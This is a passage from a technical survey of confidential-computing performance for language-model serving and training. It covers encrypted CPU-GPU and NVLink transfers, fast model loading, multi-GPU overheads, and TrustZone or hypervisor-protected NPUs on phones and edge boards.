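| Synchronous scheduling | 4.2 ms shorter |

Launches are probably not the main problem, since one large graph did not help. They also seem to take too little time to explain the loss. Confidential mode added 8.7 milliseconds per token in the profiled run. At 12 µs per launch, that would require more than 700 launches per step, even though vLLM was already using graphs.

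Reusing memory didn't help either, so memory set-up alone can't explain the slow copies. The copies may have been waiting for other work, and the profiler may have included that wait in the copy time. That would explain why only a change in scheduling made much difference.

Launch overhead matters far more without graphs. In Asad and Grunseid's vLLM test without them, confidential mode added about 30 milliseconds per step. Yin and Wang report that running without graphs slowed both modes equally, but they don't give the figures. When a server uses graphs, waiting is more likely than launches to be the main cause of the slowdown, and Asad and Grunseid's own success with a worker thread supports this. Settling the question would require counting vLLM's launches directly and testing both remedies with the same model on the same machine.

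Small differences in these results deserve little weight. Most of Yin and Wang's B300 figures come from single runs. Asad and Grunseid found that programs run earlier could leave a confidential GPU in a bad state. In one case, this made a 2% loss look like 16% until they rebooted the machine.

### Loading the model

Loading happens once for a server that always runs the same model, but it determines how quickly an operator can start a new server or recover from a crash. On the B300, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 63 GB. Yin and Wang reduced this in stages:

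| Loader | Time |
|---|---|
| Default | 287 s |
| Eight reading threads | 57 s |
| fastsafetensors, an existing fast loader | 36 s |
| The same, with eight reusable GPU contexts | 20 s |
| The same, with contexts prepared in advance | 8.4 s |

A context is a program's session with the GPU. Each additional context speeds up copying in confidential mode, but creating and closing eight of them takes about 9 seconds. The fastest loader opens its contexts before it needs them and closes them in the background afterwards.

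Yin and Wang describe the result as recovering a 34-fold slowdown, but both loaders they compare are confidential, so there is no ordinary baseline. At the 11.3 GB/s they measured for one context, 63 GB should cross the encrypted link in less than 6 seconds. The link's bandwidth therefore explains little of the default loader's 287 seconds, and part of the gain might also be available on an ordinary server. The 8.4 seconds is the best result from a warm start.

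Loading time matters most when one GPU takes turns running several models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested this setup on an H100 with three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, loading only one at a time. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential mode, which means confidential mode reduced it by roughly 31 to 41%. With a limit of 40 seconds per request, the confidential server met the deadline for 50% of requests and the ordinary one for 70%. With a limit of 80 seconds, both met it for more than 90%. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to encryption during loading. A faster loader might reduce it considerably, but they didn't test one.

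### Moving the KV cache

When a busy server runs out of GPU memory for its KV cache, it moves parts of the cache to the CPU's memory and copies them back when a user continues a conversation. In Yin and Wang's test, each request had to restore 1.1 GiB, and confidential mode added 530 milliseconds to the wait for the first token. At the speeds they measured for one context, the copy should take about 105 milliseconds in confidential mode and 21 without it, which explains only a small part of the added wait. They attribute the delay to the restored data competing with the scheduler's small copies. Synchronous scheduling cut the wait from 935 to 413 milliseconds, almost the same as without confidential mode, which supports this explanation.

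The server can also move less data. By default, vLLM copied gigabytes of cache to the CPU and brought only megabytes back. Yin and Wang set it to save only blocks it had seen at least twice. On the RTX Pro 6000, this reduced the data sent to the CPU from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB and the wait for the first token from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds. But the server may have to process a prompt again the first time it is repeated.

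### Encrypting before the GPU asks

Some servers have to move large amounts of data, for example because the model is larger than the GPU's memory. Tan and colleagues ran OPT-66B, which needs 132 GB, on an H100 with 80 GB. The server kept some of the weights in the CPU's memory and sent them to the GPU when needed. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 83 to 88%. With OPT-30B, which fits in GPU memory, confidential mode reduced performance by 33 to 53% when the server moved the KV cache back and forth.

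Their system, PipeLLM, encrypts data before the serving program requests it. Each encrypted message is valid for only one value of the counter that protects the link against replayed messages, so PipeLLM has to predict both what the GPU will need and when:

1. PipeLLM watches for large copies and looks for patterns. Weights usually cross in layer order, and the KV caches of paused requests usually return in the reverse of the order in which they left.
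2. It encrypts the next pieces on separate CPU threads. It chooses counter values slightly higher than it expects to need, which leaves room for small copies in between. It also write-protects the original data so that it notices any change.
3. When the program requests a copy, PipeLLM checks whether it has the right data ready. If the counter hasn't yet reached the chosen value, it advances the counter by sending one-byte dummy messages. If the counter has already passed that value, it has to encrypt the data again.

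PipeLLM reduced the loss for weights to less than 19.6% and the loss for the KV cache to between 5 and 14%, without changing the serving programs. It depends little on good predictions, since performance fell by only 8.3% when the researchers made it predict the wrong order every time.

Encryption on the CPU seems to limit copying speed. Tan and colleagues measured 5.8 GB/s for ordinary confidential copies and about 40 GB/s once the CPU no longer had to encrypt during the copy. Asad and Grunseid observed that each GPU session encrypts on a single CPU core, so extra contexts may help simply because they let more cores encrypt. Yin and Wang argue instead that the GPU's secure copy channels are the bottleneck, but this fits Tan and colleagues' measurements less well.

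PipeLLM gives the host new information, because the host can watch for the dummy messages to tell when the server is short of memory and how often a prediction failed. Tan and colleagues say the security implications are unclear. They rejected the simpler method of keeping the encrypted data and resending it, because the host could then recognise repeated data and replay old messages.

### Sending data straight to the GPU

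*Fastrack* (Wang, Rajat and colleagues, 2024) reduces the work on both sides of the link. Normally, the confidential VM decrypts a user's data and encrypts it again for the GPU. In Fastrack, the user and the GPU agree on a key, so the VM can forward the encrypted data unchanged. Fastrack also splits each input into up to 16 pieces, which the GPU can check for tampering in parallel. The GPU prepares for decryption while the data is still arriving and starts computing before the check finishes. If the check fails, the GPU discards the result or notifies the user that it is invalid.

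Tests of Fastrack on an H100 covered an image classifier, a recommendation model and a model for graph data. Fastrack cut running time by up to 84.6%, but only relative to the researchers' own software imitation of NVIDIA's protocol. Compared with an H100 outside confidential mode, which is a more useful baseline, the image classifier ran equally fast, while inference was 6.9% slower with the recommendation model and 38.7% slower with the graph model. Fastrack was also faster than NVIDIA's actual confidential mode on all three.

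Language models would probably gain much less because their inputs are much smaller, but the researchers did not test any. A 1,000-token prompt is only a few kilobytes, while a batch of 64 preprocessed images takes up about 38 MB. The direct key could be more useful for loading weights, since the VM would no longer have to decrypt and re-encrypt the file. But the GPU's keys change with each session, so the model owner would have to encrypt the whole file again every time a server started.

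## Encrypting traffic between GPUs

The largest models don't fit on one GPU. Llama-3-70B, for example, needs 140 GB, and an H100 has 80 GB. Operators also spread smaller models over several GPUs to get faster answers. The GPUs then exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. In an eight-GPU server, NVLink runs through chips called NVSwitches. Like the data that leaves an enclave, these intermediate results can reveal the weights, so they need protection.

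### What each arrangement sends

In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every large weight matrix. With two GPUs, for example, the last feed-forward multiplication becomes

AW_down = A₁W₁ + A₂W₂

where each GPU has half the rows of W_down and the matching half of A. Neither GPU has the full answer, so they perform an all-reduce, in which every GPU contributes an array of numbers and receives the sum. A block usually needs two of these, one after attention and one after the feed-forward module.

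In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds several consecutive blocks and passes its output to the next GPU. In data parallelism, each GPU has a complete copy of the model and handles different inputs. The copies don't need to communicate when serving users, but in training they must combine their gradients, the corrections each copy calculates for the weights. Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs. Each token's vector travels to the GPUs that hold its experts, and the results travel back. This exchange, called an all-to-all, often consists of many small messages.

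The table below is calculated for Llama-3-70B on eight GPUs, with two bytes per number. It uses the model's published dimensions of 80 blocks and vectors of 8,192 numbers.

| Arrangement | Traffic for one decoded token |
|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 160 all-reduces of 16 KB |
| Pipeline parallelism | 7 transfers of 16 KB |
| Data parallelism | none |

Processing a 1,000-token prompt in one batch makes each message a thousand times larger than for a single token. Bandwidth therefore matters most in prefill and the delay per message in decode, as with crossings between an enclave and a GPU.

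### Whole groups on Hopper, partitions on Blackwell

On Hopper, a confidential VM gets either one GPU or all eight, so a customer who needs two connected GPUs has to take all eight. The eight-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, assigns the GPUs and their four NVSwitches to one VM. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but NVIDIA left NVLink traffic between the GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. NVIDIA also extended attestation to cover the switches.

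This design keeps other tenants off the links but doesn't protect against someone who taps the wires. A respondent on NVIDIA's developer forum confirmed this in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, calling the mode an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security". The respondent added that equipment for decoding NVLink may be hard to get, the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and the customer might notice errors or lost speed. These obstacles would deter a dishonest technician more than a government.

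Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic (NVLE) for up to eight GPUs in one VM. According to a respondent in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the links have their own cryptographic hardware that works at nearly full speed. Software support came later than the chips. A user in the same thread set up a confidential VM with eight GPUs and found no NVLink, but according to a later post, eight B200s worked with full encryption under driver version 590.

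Blackwell also lets several tenants share one set of switches. On an eight-GPU B300 server, Yin and Wang found 15 possible partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four, four with two and eight with one. A tenant who needs three GPUs therefore has to take four. Activating or removing a partition took 10 to 20 seconds. When two confidential VMs with two GPUs each ran side by side, each detected only its own GPUs.

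Inside one of these two-GPU partitions, data moved between the GPUs at 510 GB/s, about 45 times as fast as a single context could copy data from the CPU. With NVLink switched off, NVIDIA's communication library fell back to an ordinary network protocol and transferred data at about 10 MB/s. Yin and Wang did not run computing workloads on larger partitions because of a software problem with four GPUs and a bug in the program that manages the switches with eight. They also didn't measure how much NVLink encryption reduces speed.

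### How much bandwidth encryption takes

Asad and Grunseid compared four B200s with confidential mode on and off:

| Test | Mode off | Mode on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads by the copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Writes by the copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −11% |
| Reads by the compute cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
| Writes by the compute cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18% |
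| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Delay of a small write to another GPU | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | about 4 times as long |

The first four rows apparently add up the speeds of all twelve sender-receiver pairs. If so, each pair runs at roughly 760 GB/s without encryption. Asad and Grunseid put the loss at about 10% for both all-reduce and all-to-all, but the speeds they report work out to losses of 16% and 13%. Either way, the loss is far smaller than on the CPU-GPU path, where copies ran at about a fifth of normal speed.

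They expect the longer delay for small writes to hurt expert parallelism in particular. But the two write times are very close to the 3.45 and 15.7 µs they measured for launching any kernel. If the test launched a new kernel for each write, most of the extra 11 µs may come from the launch rather than from NVLink, and a CUDA graph would remove most of it.

### Serving a model on four or eight GPUs

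Asad and Grunseid's main serving test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, about 6 billion of them active for each token. They ran it with tensor parallelism and the scheduling fixes from the previous section. With 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers and 32 simultaneous requests, confidential mode reduced throughput by 2.8% in one session on eight GPUs, 3.6% in another, and 1.5% on four GPUs. Each result is based on the medians of five runs per mode.

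The paper attributes the smaller performance loss on four GPUs to reduced encrypted traffic, because fewer GPUs take part in each all-reduce. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so an operator with eight GPUs could run two separate copies of the model and serve nearly twice as many users, with or without encryption.

The loss was much larger for short answers. The first two columns of this table give the results for eight GPUs, and the others show how long the server took to produce 32 answers, calculated from its throughput.

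| Answer length | Loss of throughput | Mode off | Mode on | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% | 4.8 s | 5.6 s | 0.8 s |
| 512 tokens | 10.1% | 7.1 s | 7.9 s | 0.8 s |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% | 12.8 s | 13.8 s | 1.0 s |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1% | 25.9 s | 26.2 s | 0.3 s |

The last row comes from a single run. The repeated runs at that length imply that confidential mode added 0.7 to 0.9 seconds, in line with the other rows. The added time was nearly the same however long the answers were, so it must come mostly from processing the prompts (prefill). Asad and Grunseid attribute it to the large all-reduces in prefill, which use the full bandwidth of the links. In decode, the messages are small and the GPUs spend much of their time fetching weights from memory.

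Lost bandwidth can't account for all of it, though. Without confidential mode, doubling the answer from 256 to 512 tokens added 2.3 seconds, which leaves about 2.5 of the original 4.8 seconds for processing the prompts and other fixed work. Even if the GPUs had spent all 2.5 seconds sending data to each other, an 18% loss of bandwidth would have added only about 0.55 seconds. The loss for 256-token answers was also about 15% on four GPUs, so using fewer GPUs didn't help there.

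Slower kernel launches probably contribute, since Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 µs per launch in a protected group of eight GPUs. They also found that the GPUs were busier in confidential mode and took this as a sign that the GPUs were encrypting NVLink traffic. But a GPU can also count as busy while a communication kernel waits for data.

The results in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* fit this reading. The company tested Qwen3.5-397B, another mixture-of-experts model, on a B300 server. Throughput fell by 2.0 to 7.5% with 1,024-token prompts and answers, depending on the number of simultaneous requests, and by 1.0 to 3.6% with 8,192-token prompts. The advertised 98% of normal performance is therefore near the better end of the company's results. NVIDIA lists slower work submission and lower CPU-GPU bandwidth as the possible causes, but not NVLink encryption.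 It doesn't state how many GPUs served the model or how it divided the work among them.

### Longer prompts

Asad and Grunseid also varied the prompt length in two other set-ups, with 32 requests and 256-token answers. MiniMax-M2.7 ran on four GPUs with its attention modules split across pairs of GPUs. Qwen3.5-397B ran on eight GPUs, each holding a complete copy of the attention modules and a share of the experts.

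| Prompt length | MiniMax-M2.7, split attention | Qwen3.5-397B, unsplit attention |
|---|---|---|
| 4k tokens | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8k tokens | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16k tokens | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32k tokens | 14.5% | 1.9% |

With split attention, every prompt token adds to the all-reduces. If answers stay at 256 tokens, longer prompts also make the server spend a larger share of its time processing the prompt, when traffic is heavy. Without split attention, the GPUs still exchange tokens for the experts but not attention results. As the prompt grows, computation then takes up a larger share of the time, and the fixed delays matter less.

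Asad and Grunseid therefore recommend expert and data parallelism over tensor parallelism for long prompts. This makes sense, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of splitting attention, because the two set-ups also differ in model and number of GPUs. In another test, MiniMax-M2.7 with tensor parallelism over all eight GPUs had no measurable loss with 32k-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. An operator should test both arrangements with the model and answer lengths the service will use. Asad and Grunseid also write that pipeline parallelism adds almost no overhead in confidential mode, but they report no measurements of it.

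### Training

Data-parallel training sends far more data, because the gradients are as numerous as the weights and every GPU needs their sum after each batch. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied what happens when the GPUs encrypt this traffic. The usual method is a ring all-reduce:

1. Each of n GPUs cuts its gradients into n pieces and passes one piece to its neighbour. The neighbour adds its own numbers and passes on the sum. After n − 1 steps, each GPU has the complete sum of one piece.
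2. The GPUs pass the completed pieces around the ring in another n − 1 steps.

At each step of an all-reduce, a GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. With n GPUs, each performs 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations per all-reduce, or 12 with four GPUs. PyTorch starts an all-reduce whenever it has collected a certain amount of gradient data, so that the transfer overlaps with computation. For GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, each training step involved 142 all-reduces and therefore 1,704 cryptographic operations per GPU.

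With four GPUs, encryption made training GPT-2-XL 41.6 times slower. Lee and colleagues then collected more gradients before each transfer, which cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9 in their tuning test. Each larger transfer took 1.6 times as long to encrypt and check, but the total encryption and checking time fell by 90%. Training was still slower than without encryption, by 3.03 times on four GPUs and 1.62 times on two.

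These results come from encryption programs that Lee and colleagues wrote and ran on the GPUs, not from NVIDIA's NVLink encryption, because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver for confidential training on several GPUs. They checked the programs against a real confidential H100, but only with one GPU. They also trained GPT-2-XL on a single example per GPU at a time, which left little computation to overlap with the transfers.

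On eight B200s, which encrypt traffic in the links themselves, Asad and Grunseid measured much smaller slowdowns:

| Model and arrangement | Mode off | Mode on | Increase in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41B dense, 16-bit, tensor parallelism | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 43B mixture of experts, expert parallelism | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |
| 41B dense, 8-bit, tensor parallelism | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |

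They summarise the overhead as 10 to 13%, which leaves out the 8-bit run. They suggest that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the computation but not the transfers, so encryption affects a larger share of each step. But the 8-bit run was slower than the 16-bit one even without confidential mode, so the reason for its higher overhead is unclear.

The gap between the two studies doesn't show how much the new hardware helped, because Lee and colleagues emulated encryption and trained small models with data parallelism, while Asad and Grunseid used real link encryption on larger models with tensor and expert parallelism. The type of parallelism alone makes a large difference. When Lee and colleagues used fully sharded data parallelism, which divides the weights among the GPUs and sends them when needed, emulated encryption slowed training by only 21% on two GPUs. With that method, the links carry the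 weights, so a thief who could read the traffic wouldn't have to reconstruct them. For a company planning to train on B200s, the 11 to 24% range is the better guide, although it doesn't cover plain data parallelism.

### What the tenant cannot check

On a shared Blackwell server, the host runs Fabric Manager, the program that sets the NVSwitches' routing tables. Yin and Wang point out that a tenant can check the confidential VM, the GPUs' attestation reports and whether the links appear healthy, but not which version of Fabric Manager the host is running, how the host has configured it, or what the routing tables contain. Blackwell therefore encrypts the traffic that Hopper's Protected PCIe leaves readable, but it leaves the host in control of the switches, which Protected PCIe attests.

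How serious this is depends on where the encryption ends. If each pair of GPUs shares a key, as Lee and colleagues assume, a host that misroutes data can disrupt the work or observe when messages pass, but can't read them. If each link is encrypted separately, the switches handle plaintext, and their configuration matters much more. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks multicast, in which a switch sends one message to several GPUs. This is consistent with each pair having its own key, since only one recipient could then read an encrypted message, but it doesn't prove that keys are assigned this way.

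Yin and Wang suggest signing the routing tables and moving Fabric Manager into a protected VM that tenants can attest. Until then, a model owner who doesn't trust the host can avoid relying on Fabric Manager by using a single GPU, if the model fits on one.

### Between servers and across a rack

Models that need more than eight GPUs usually run on several servers. A network card can ordinarily read a GPU's memory directly, using a technique called GPUDirect RDMA, but Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this. Data must instead go from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to the second GPU. Both transfers between a CPU and a GPU use the slow encrypted path.

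This is a problem for services that run prefill and decode on separate servers, because they must send the KV cache from one to the other. At about 10 GB/s, the 1.3 GB cache of a 10,000-token context in Llama-3-8B would take 0.13 seconds to leave the first GPU and 0.13 seconds to enter the second, or 0.26 seconds in total if the two transfers don't overlap. Asad and Grunseid did not measure such a service. They expect TDISP, the direct path described earlier, to solve the problem once both the GPU and the network card support it.

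NVIDIA's other approach is to put more GPUs inside one protected system. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus between them, including the whole NVLink network. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that systems from NVIDIA's partners were planned for the second half of 2026. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* cites NVIDIA's claim that traffic on the wider network can be encrypted at up to 800 gigabits per second, or 100 GB/s.

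NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises "near-unencrypted performance" for the rack but gives no measurements. NVIDIA also promised encrypted NVLink on Blackwell without compromising performance, but the B200's links lost 11 to 18% of their bandwidth. A buyer should therefore ask for tests with confidential mode on and off, using the same model and the same division of work among the GPUs. The buyer should also ask whether attestation covers the software that configures the rack's switches.

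## Protected accelerators on phones and edge devices

Phones and small computer boards have no GPU with a confidential mode, but they also avoid the slow encrypted link between CPU and GPU. The CPU, the GPU and the neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator for matrix arithmetic, usually sit on one chip and share the same memory. Once the weights are in that memory, the accelerator can read them without another copy. But the operating system and other devices on the chip can also access that memory, so the weights need protection from them.

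Arm's TrustZone provides a trusted execution environment on phones. It divides the processor's time between a normal world, which runs Android and its apps, and a secure world, which runs a small operating system. The processor switches between them through a monitor, the most privileged program on the device. One hardware controller blocks the normal world from accessing up to eight memory regions, and another determines which world can operate a device such as the NPU. Manufacturers normally leave the NPU in the normal world permanently because apps use it for tasks such as recognising text in photos. To run a secret model at full speed, the secure world has to take control of the NPU temporarily and return it without exposing the weights.

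### Trust in the host, the accelerator or both

Chenxu Wang, Junjie Huang and colleagues classified 51 designs for protected accelerators in *SoK: Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs*, a survey for the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They sorted the designs by which component controls the protection:

| What controls the protection | All designs | Designs with CPU and accelerator on one chip | Examples |
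|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged software on the CPU | 16 | 11 | StrongBox, CAGE |
| Hardware in or beside the accelerator | 31 | 5 | NVIDIA's H100 |
| Both together | 4 | 1 | Intel TDX Connect |

Phone designs mostly rely on the CPU to protect the weights because it already has isolation hardware, while the accelerator usually has no security features. A manufacturer can add a design that relies on the CPU through software, but anyone who compromises the privileged software can get the weights.

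Designs that rely on the CPU also differ in where the accelerator's driver runs. StrongBox (2022), built for Arm GPUs, leaves the driver in the normal world and has the monitor guard secret jobs, which avoids having to trust a large driver. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025) object in *ASGARD* that StrongBox puts GPU-specific code in the monitor, where a bug would endanger the whole device.

CAGE (2024) and Portal (2025) use Arm CCA, the planned successor that adds confidential VMs. CCA can protect any number of separate 4 KB pages, but its page check can't make a page read-only. CAGE keeps the GPU driver outside the protected zone, while Portal puts it inside. Huang and colleagues cite an attack on designs with an unprotected driver, including StrongBox and CAGE, in which malicious microcontroller firmware could steal the protected data. This favours Portal's choice, although putting the driver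 inside means trusting more code. Moon and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that no CCA hardware was available, so designs for existing phones have had to use older features.

### One job on a borrowed NPU

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TZ-LLM*, run an entire language model in TrustZone's secure world. The NPU does the matrix multiplications, and the CPU computes attention and normalisation. The full NPU driver stays in the normal world, where it manages power and the queue of jobs. A second driver in the secure world, with only about 1,000 lines of code, runs the secret jobs:

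1. The secure driver places the job's commands, page table and buffers in protected memory and gives the job a number. It then adds an empty placeholder to the ordinary driver's queue.
2. The ordinary driver works through the queue, which also contains jobs from apps. When it reaches the placeholder, it hands over the NPU.
3. The secure driver blocks the normal world from the NPU's control registers and redirects the NPU's completion signals to the secure world.
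4. It waits for any ordinary job still running to finish, and only then gives the NPU access to protected memory. In the reverse order, an app's unfinished job could read the weights.
5. It checks that the job is ready, hasn't run before and has the next number in the sequence. A compromised ordinary driver therefore can't repeat jobs or change their order.
6. The NPU runs the job and signals completion. The secure driver removes its access to protected memory, returns it to the normal world and tells the ordinary driver to continue.

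Steps 2 to 6 add a fixed delay, much like a crossing in partitioned inference, but the weights and activations stay in place and need no masks. The small driver keeps this delay short. If each world had a full driver, a switch would take 32 milliseconds because the new driver would have to set up the NPU again. Switching once for each of the 128 round trips in the earlier Llama-3-8B example would then add about four seconds per token. In TZ-LLM, changing worlds and permissions took 1.6 to 2.7% of the time to the first token and 2.3 to 5.7% of decoding time.

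### Loading the model

Memory is a bigger problem than switching. Llama-3-8B takes up about 8 GB with one byte per weight, and phones have at most 24 GB. Reserving 8 GB permanently would leave too little for apps, so the secure world has to claim the memory when the user asks a question. TrustZone can protect only a few regions, so the model also needs one contiguous block of memory, and Linux has to move other programs' data out of that block.

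Wang and colleagues timed a simple version that starts from scratch for each request. The storage read time is calculated from the device's measured speed.

| Step for Llama-3-8B | Time |
|---|---|
| Starting the inference program | 2.3 s |
| Clearing the memory | up to 4.2 s |
| Reading 8 GB from flash storage at 2 GB/s | about 4 s |
| Decrypting the weights | 0.9 s |

Together these steps add 11.6 seconds before the model starts processing the prompt. Decryption is the shortest step and the only one done purely for secrecy.

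TZ-LLM hides much of this delay by loading the weights in the order the model uses them. While the NPU works on one layer, the CPU clears memory for later layers and decrypts their weights. The storage system reads encrypted weights directly into memory that the normal world can still access. The secure world then blocks the normal world's access to that memory and decrypts the weights there, which avoids the extra copy a bounce buffer would require. TZ-LLM also restores the inference program from a copy saved after startup instead of starting it again.

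After answering a request, TZ-LLM can keep the model's first layers in memory and release the others, starting from the last. This keeps the protected region contiguous and lets the next request start on the layers still in memory while the others load. A mixture-of-experts model benefits less, because TZ-LLM loads every expert, including those the prompt doesn't need.

### Speed compared with an unprotected model

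The prototype ran on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small board with a Rockchip RK3588 processor, 16 GB of memory and an NPU rated at 6 trillion operations per second. Wang and colleagues tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights, at one byte per weight. They filled much of the memory with other data to make loading as hard as possible.

The fairest comparison is with an unprotected model that also loads from storage while it computes:

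| Prompt length | Extra time to first token, across the four models |
|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 2.5 to 22.3% |
| 128 tokens | 22.2 to 55.3% |
| 512 tokens | 10.2 to 15.2% |

Protection slows medium-length prompts the most. With short prompts, reading from flash storage is the bottleneck, so the CPU has time to clear memory and decrypt the weights. With long prompts, the CPU can finish that work while the NPU computes. With medium-length prompts, the CPU is the bottleneck because it has to clear memory, decrypt the weights and do its share of the model's computation.

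TZ-LLM took 13.0 to 18.9% longer to start answering 512-token prompts than an unprotected model already in memory, and for some shorter prompts the overhead reached 8.5 times. A phone maker would therefore have to decide how much memory to set aside for storing layers. Once the answer started, protection slowed decoding by 1.3 to 4.9%.

The paper's most impressive result is that TZ-LLM cut the wait for the first token by up to 90.9% compared with the simple version, which runs on the CPU alone. Most of that gain comes from using the NPU, which processed Llama-3-8B's prompts 12.5 times faster than the CPU. Decoding depends mostly on memory speed, and there TZ-LLM was only 0.9 to 23.2% faster than the CPU version. The CPU and NPU read weights from the same memory, so the NPU lacks the bandwidth advantage that a server GPU has. For a short prompt and a long answer, running everything on the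 CPU inside the secure world may be nearly as good.

Ordinary apps also lose some speed. When an image-recognition app and the language model shared the NPU, protection slowed the app by up to 3.8% and the model by up to 3.0%, on top of the slowdown from sharing. CPU benchmark scores fell by up to 6.7% while TZ-LLM moved other programs' data and processed the prompt, but the drop was negligible during decoding.

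### Giving the NPU to a virtual machine

Moon and colleagues' system, ASGARD, puts the model in a virtual machine with ordinary Linux and assigns the NPU to it. They avoid TrustZone's secure world because its small operating system can't run the manufacturer's closed NPU software. ASGARD extends pKVM, a small hypervisor for Arm devices that keeps protected virtual machines separate from Android.

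When the virtual machine requests the NPU, the hypervisor makes the NPU's control registers available only to that machine. It also configures the chip's memory-access units so that the NPU is the only device that can read the machine's memory. When the hypervisor reassigns the NPU, it resets the NPU to clear leftover data. On existing chips, this reset relies on firmware to erase software-writable registers and memory, so some hidden hardware state could survive.

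The virtual machine can then use the NPU directly, without encrypting or masking anything. Most of the overhead comes from interrupts, the signals the NPU sends when it finishes its work or reaches an operation it can't perform. The untrusted host handles these signals, so each one forces the processor to leave the virtual machine. ASGARD rearranges the model's operations to reduce these exits. For SSD-MobileNetV1, a small object detector, it cut them from 13 to 2, and inference was 1.36% faster than without protection. This was the best result on an RK3588S, a close relative of Wang and colleagues' processor. The tested models were small and handled object detection and text understanding, so the result is weak evidence of how an 8-billion-weight language model would perform.

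Wang and colleagues considered protecting memory with a hypervisor but rejected the idea. A hypervisor adds a second address lookup to programs in the normal world, which slowed benchmarks on their board by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst. Unlike TZ-LLM's approach of moving data to clear one large region of memory, a hypervisor slows apps for as long as the protection is active. But it can protect scattered pages, so it doesn't need to clear such a region. A phone that uses its model all day might lose less performance with a hypervisor, while one that uses it occasionally would probably do better with TZ-LLM's approach.

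### Why memory often stays unencrypted

TZ-LLM and ASGARD stop software from reading the weights, but they leave them unencrypted in the memory chips. The person they need to guard against owns the device and could attach a probe or remove the memory. Both papers exclude such physical attacks. Huang and colleagues found that 30 of the 51 designs they surveyed, including StrongBox, CAGE, Portal and ASGARD, lack some encryption needed against physical attackers.

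Encryption is hard to add because the chip must also detect changes to the data. CPUs handle memory in 64-byte blocks. For each block, the hardware typically stores an 8-byte authentication code to detect tampering and a counter of about the same size to detect whether someone has restored an old version of the block. The counters also need protection, so the hardware arranges them in a tree of checks and keeps the root on the chip.

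Protecting memory in 64-byte blocks suits a program that reads small pieces of data from many places. An accelerator reads thousands or millions of consecutive bytes and has to fetch authentication codes and counters for every 64 of them. For the 112 MB feed-forward matrix in Llama-3-8B, the codes and counters would add about 28 MB, or a quarter, to the data fetched, not counting the integrity tree.

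Designers can instead give an NPU one counter for a whole tensor, such as a weight matrix. But if the CPU still protects 64-byte blocks, neither chip can use the other's encrypted data directly. The sender has to decrypt the data and re-encrypt it for the transfer, and the receiver has to decrypt it and re-encrypt it for its own memory. Huang and colleagues simulated an NPU running language models with 1.1 to 9 billion weights. Setting up the protection added 48 to 73% to prompt processing, and secure communication added 40 to 45% during decoding.

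*TensorTEE* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes hardware that protects whole tensors on both the CPU and the NPU. The CPU recognises tensors from the regular way programs read them and keeps one counter per tensor on the chip. The NPU keeps one authentication code per tensor. It can't check that code until it has read the entire tensor, so it starts computing before the check is complete. To make this safe, it marks results that depend on unchecked data and doesn't release them until the check succeeds. It still checks program code before running it. Because both chips encrypt data in the same way, they can exchange it without decrypting it first.

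In simulations of language-model training, TensorTEE was 4.0 times faster than earlier protected designs and 2.1% slower than unprotected training. In the earlier design Han and colleagues compared it with, transfers between the CPU and NPU had grown from 12% to 53% of the running time, so avoiding re-encryption was especially useful.

A phone would gain less from the faster transfers, since Han and colleagues simulated a separate NPU with its own memory. But tensor-sized protection should suit inference well, because the weights don't change after loading and one counter per matrix is enough. The KV cache changes with each token, so it would need finer tracking. GPUs are harder to protect this way because their programs read memory in blocks of many sizes. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend matching the protection to how each accelerator accesses memory. Both sets of figures come from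 simulators, so neither shows what a finished phone chip would achieve.

### Microcontrollers

Microcontrollers, the small processors in sensors, appliances and medical monitors, are less powerful than phone processors. Many have a reduced version of TrustZone, called TrustZone-M. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, June 2026) puts their secure memory at tens of kilobytes. Even compact models need far more, so a whole model generally won't fit there. Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise an earlier survey that found other defences, including masking, obfuscation and even TLS (the standard encryption for internet connections), computationally infeasible on such devices.

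Partitioned inference could fit, but the secure world would need to run a full inference program for its share of the model. On a microcontroller, the secure world also holds the device's most important keys, so a bug in that program could expose them.

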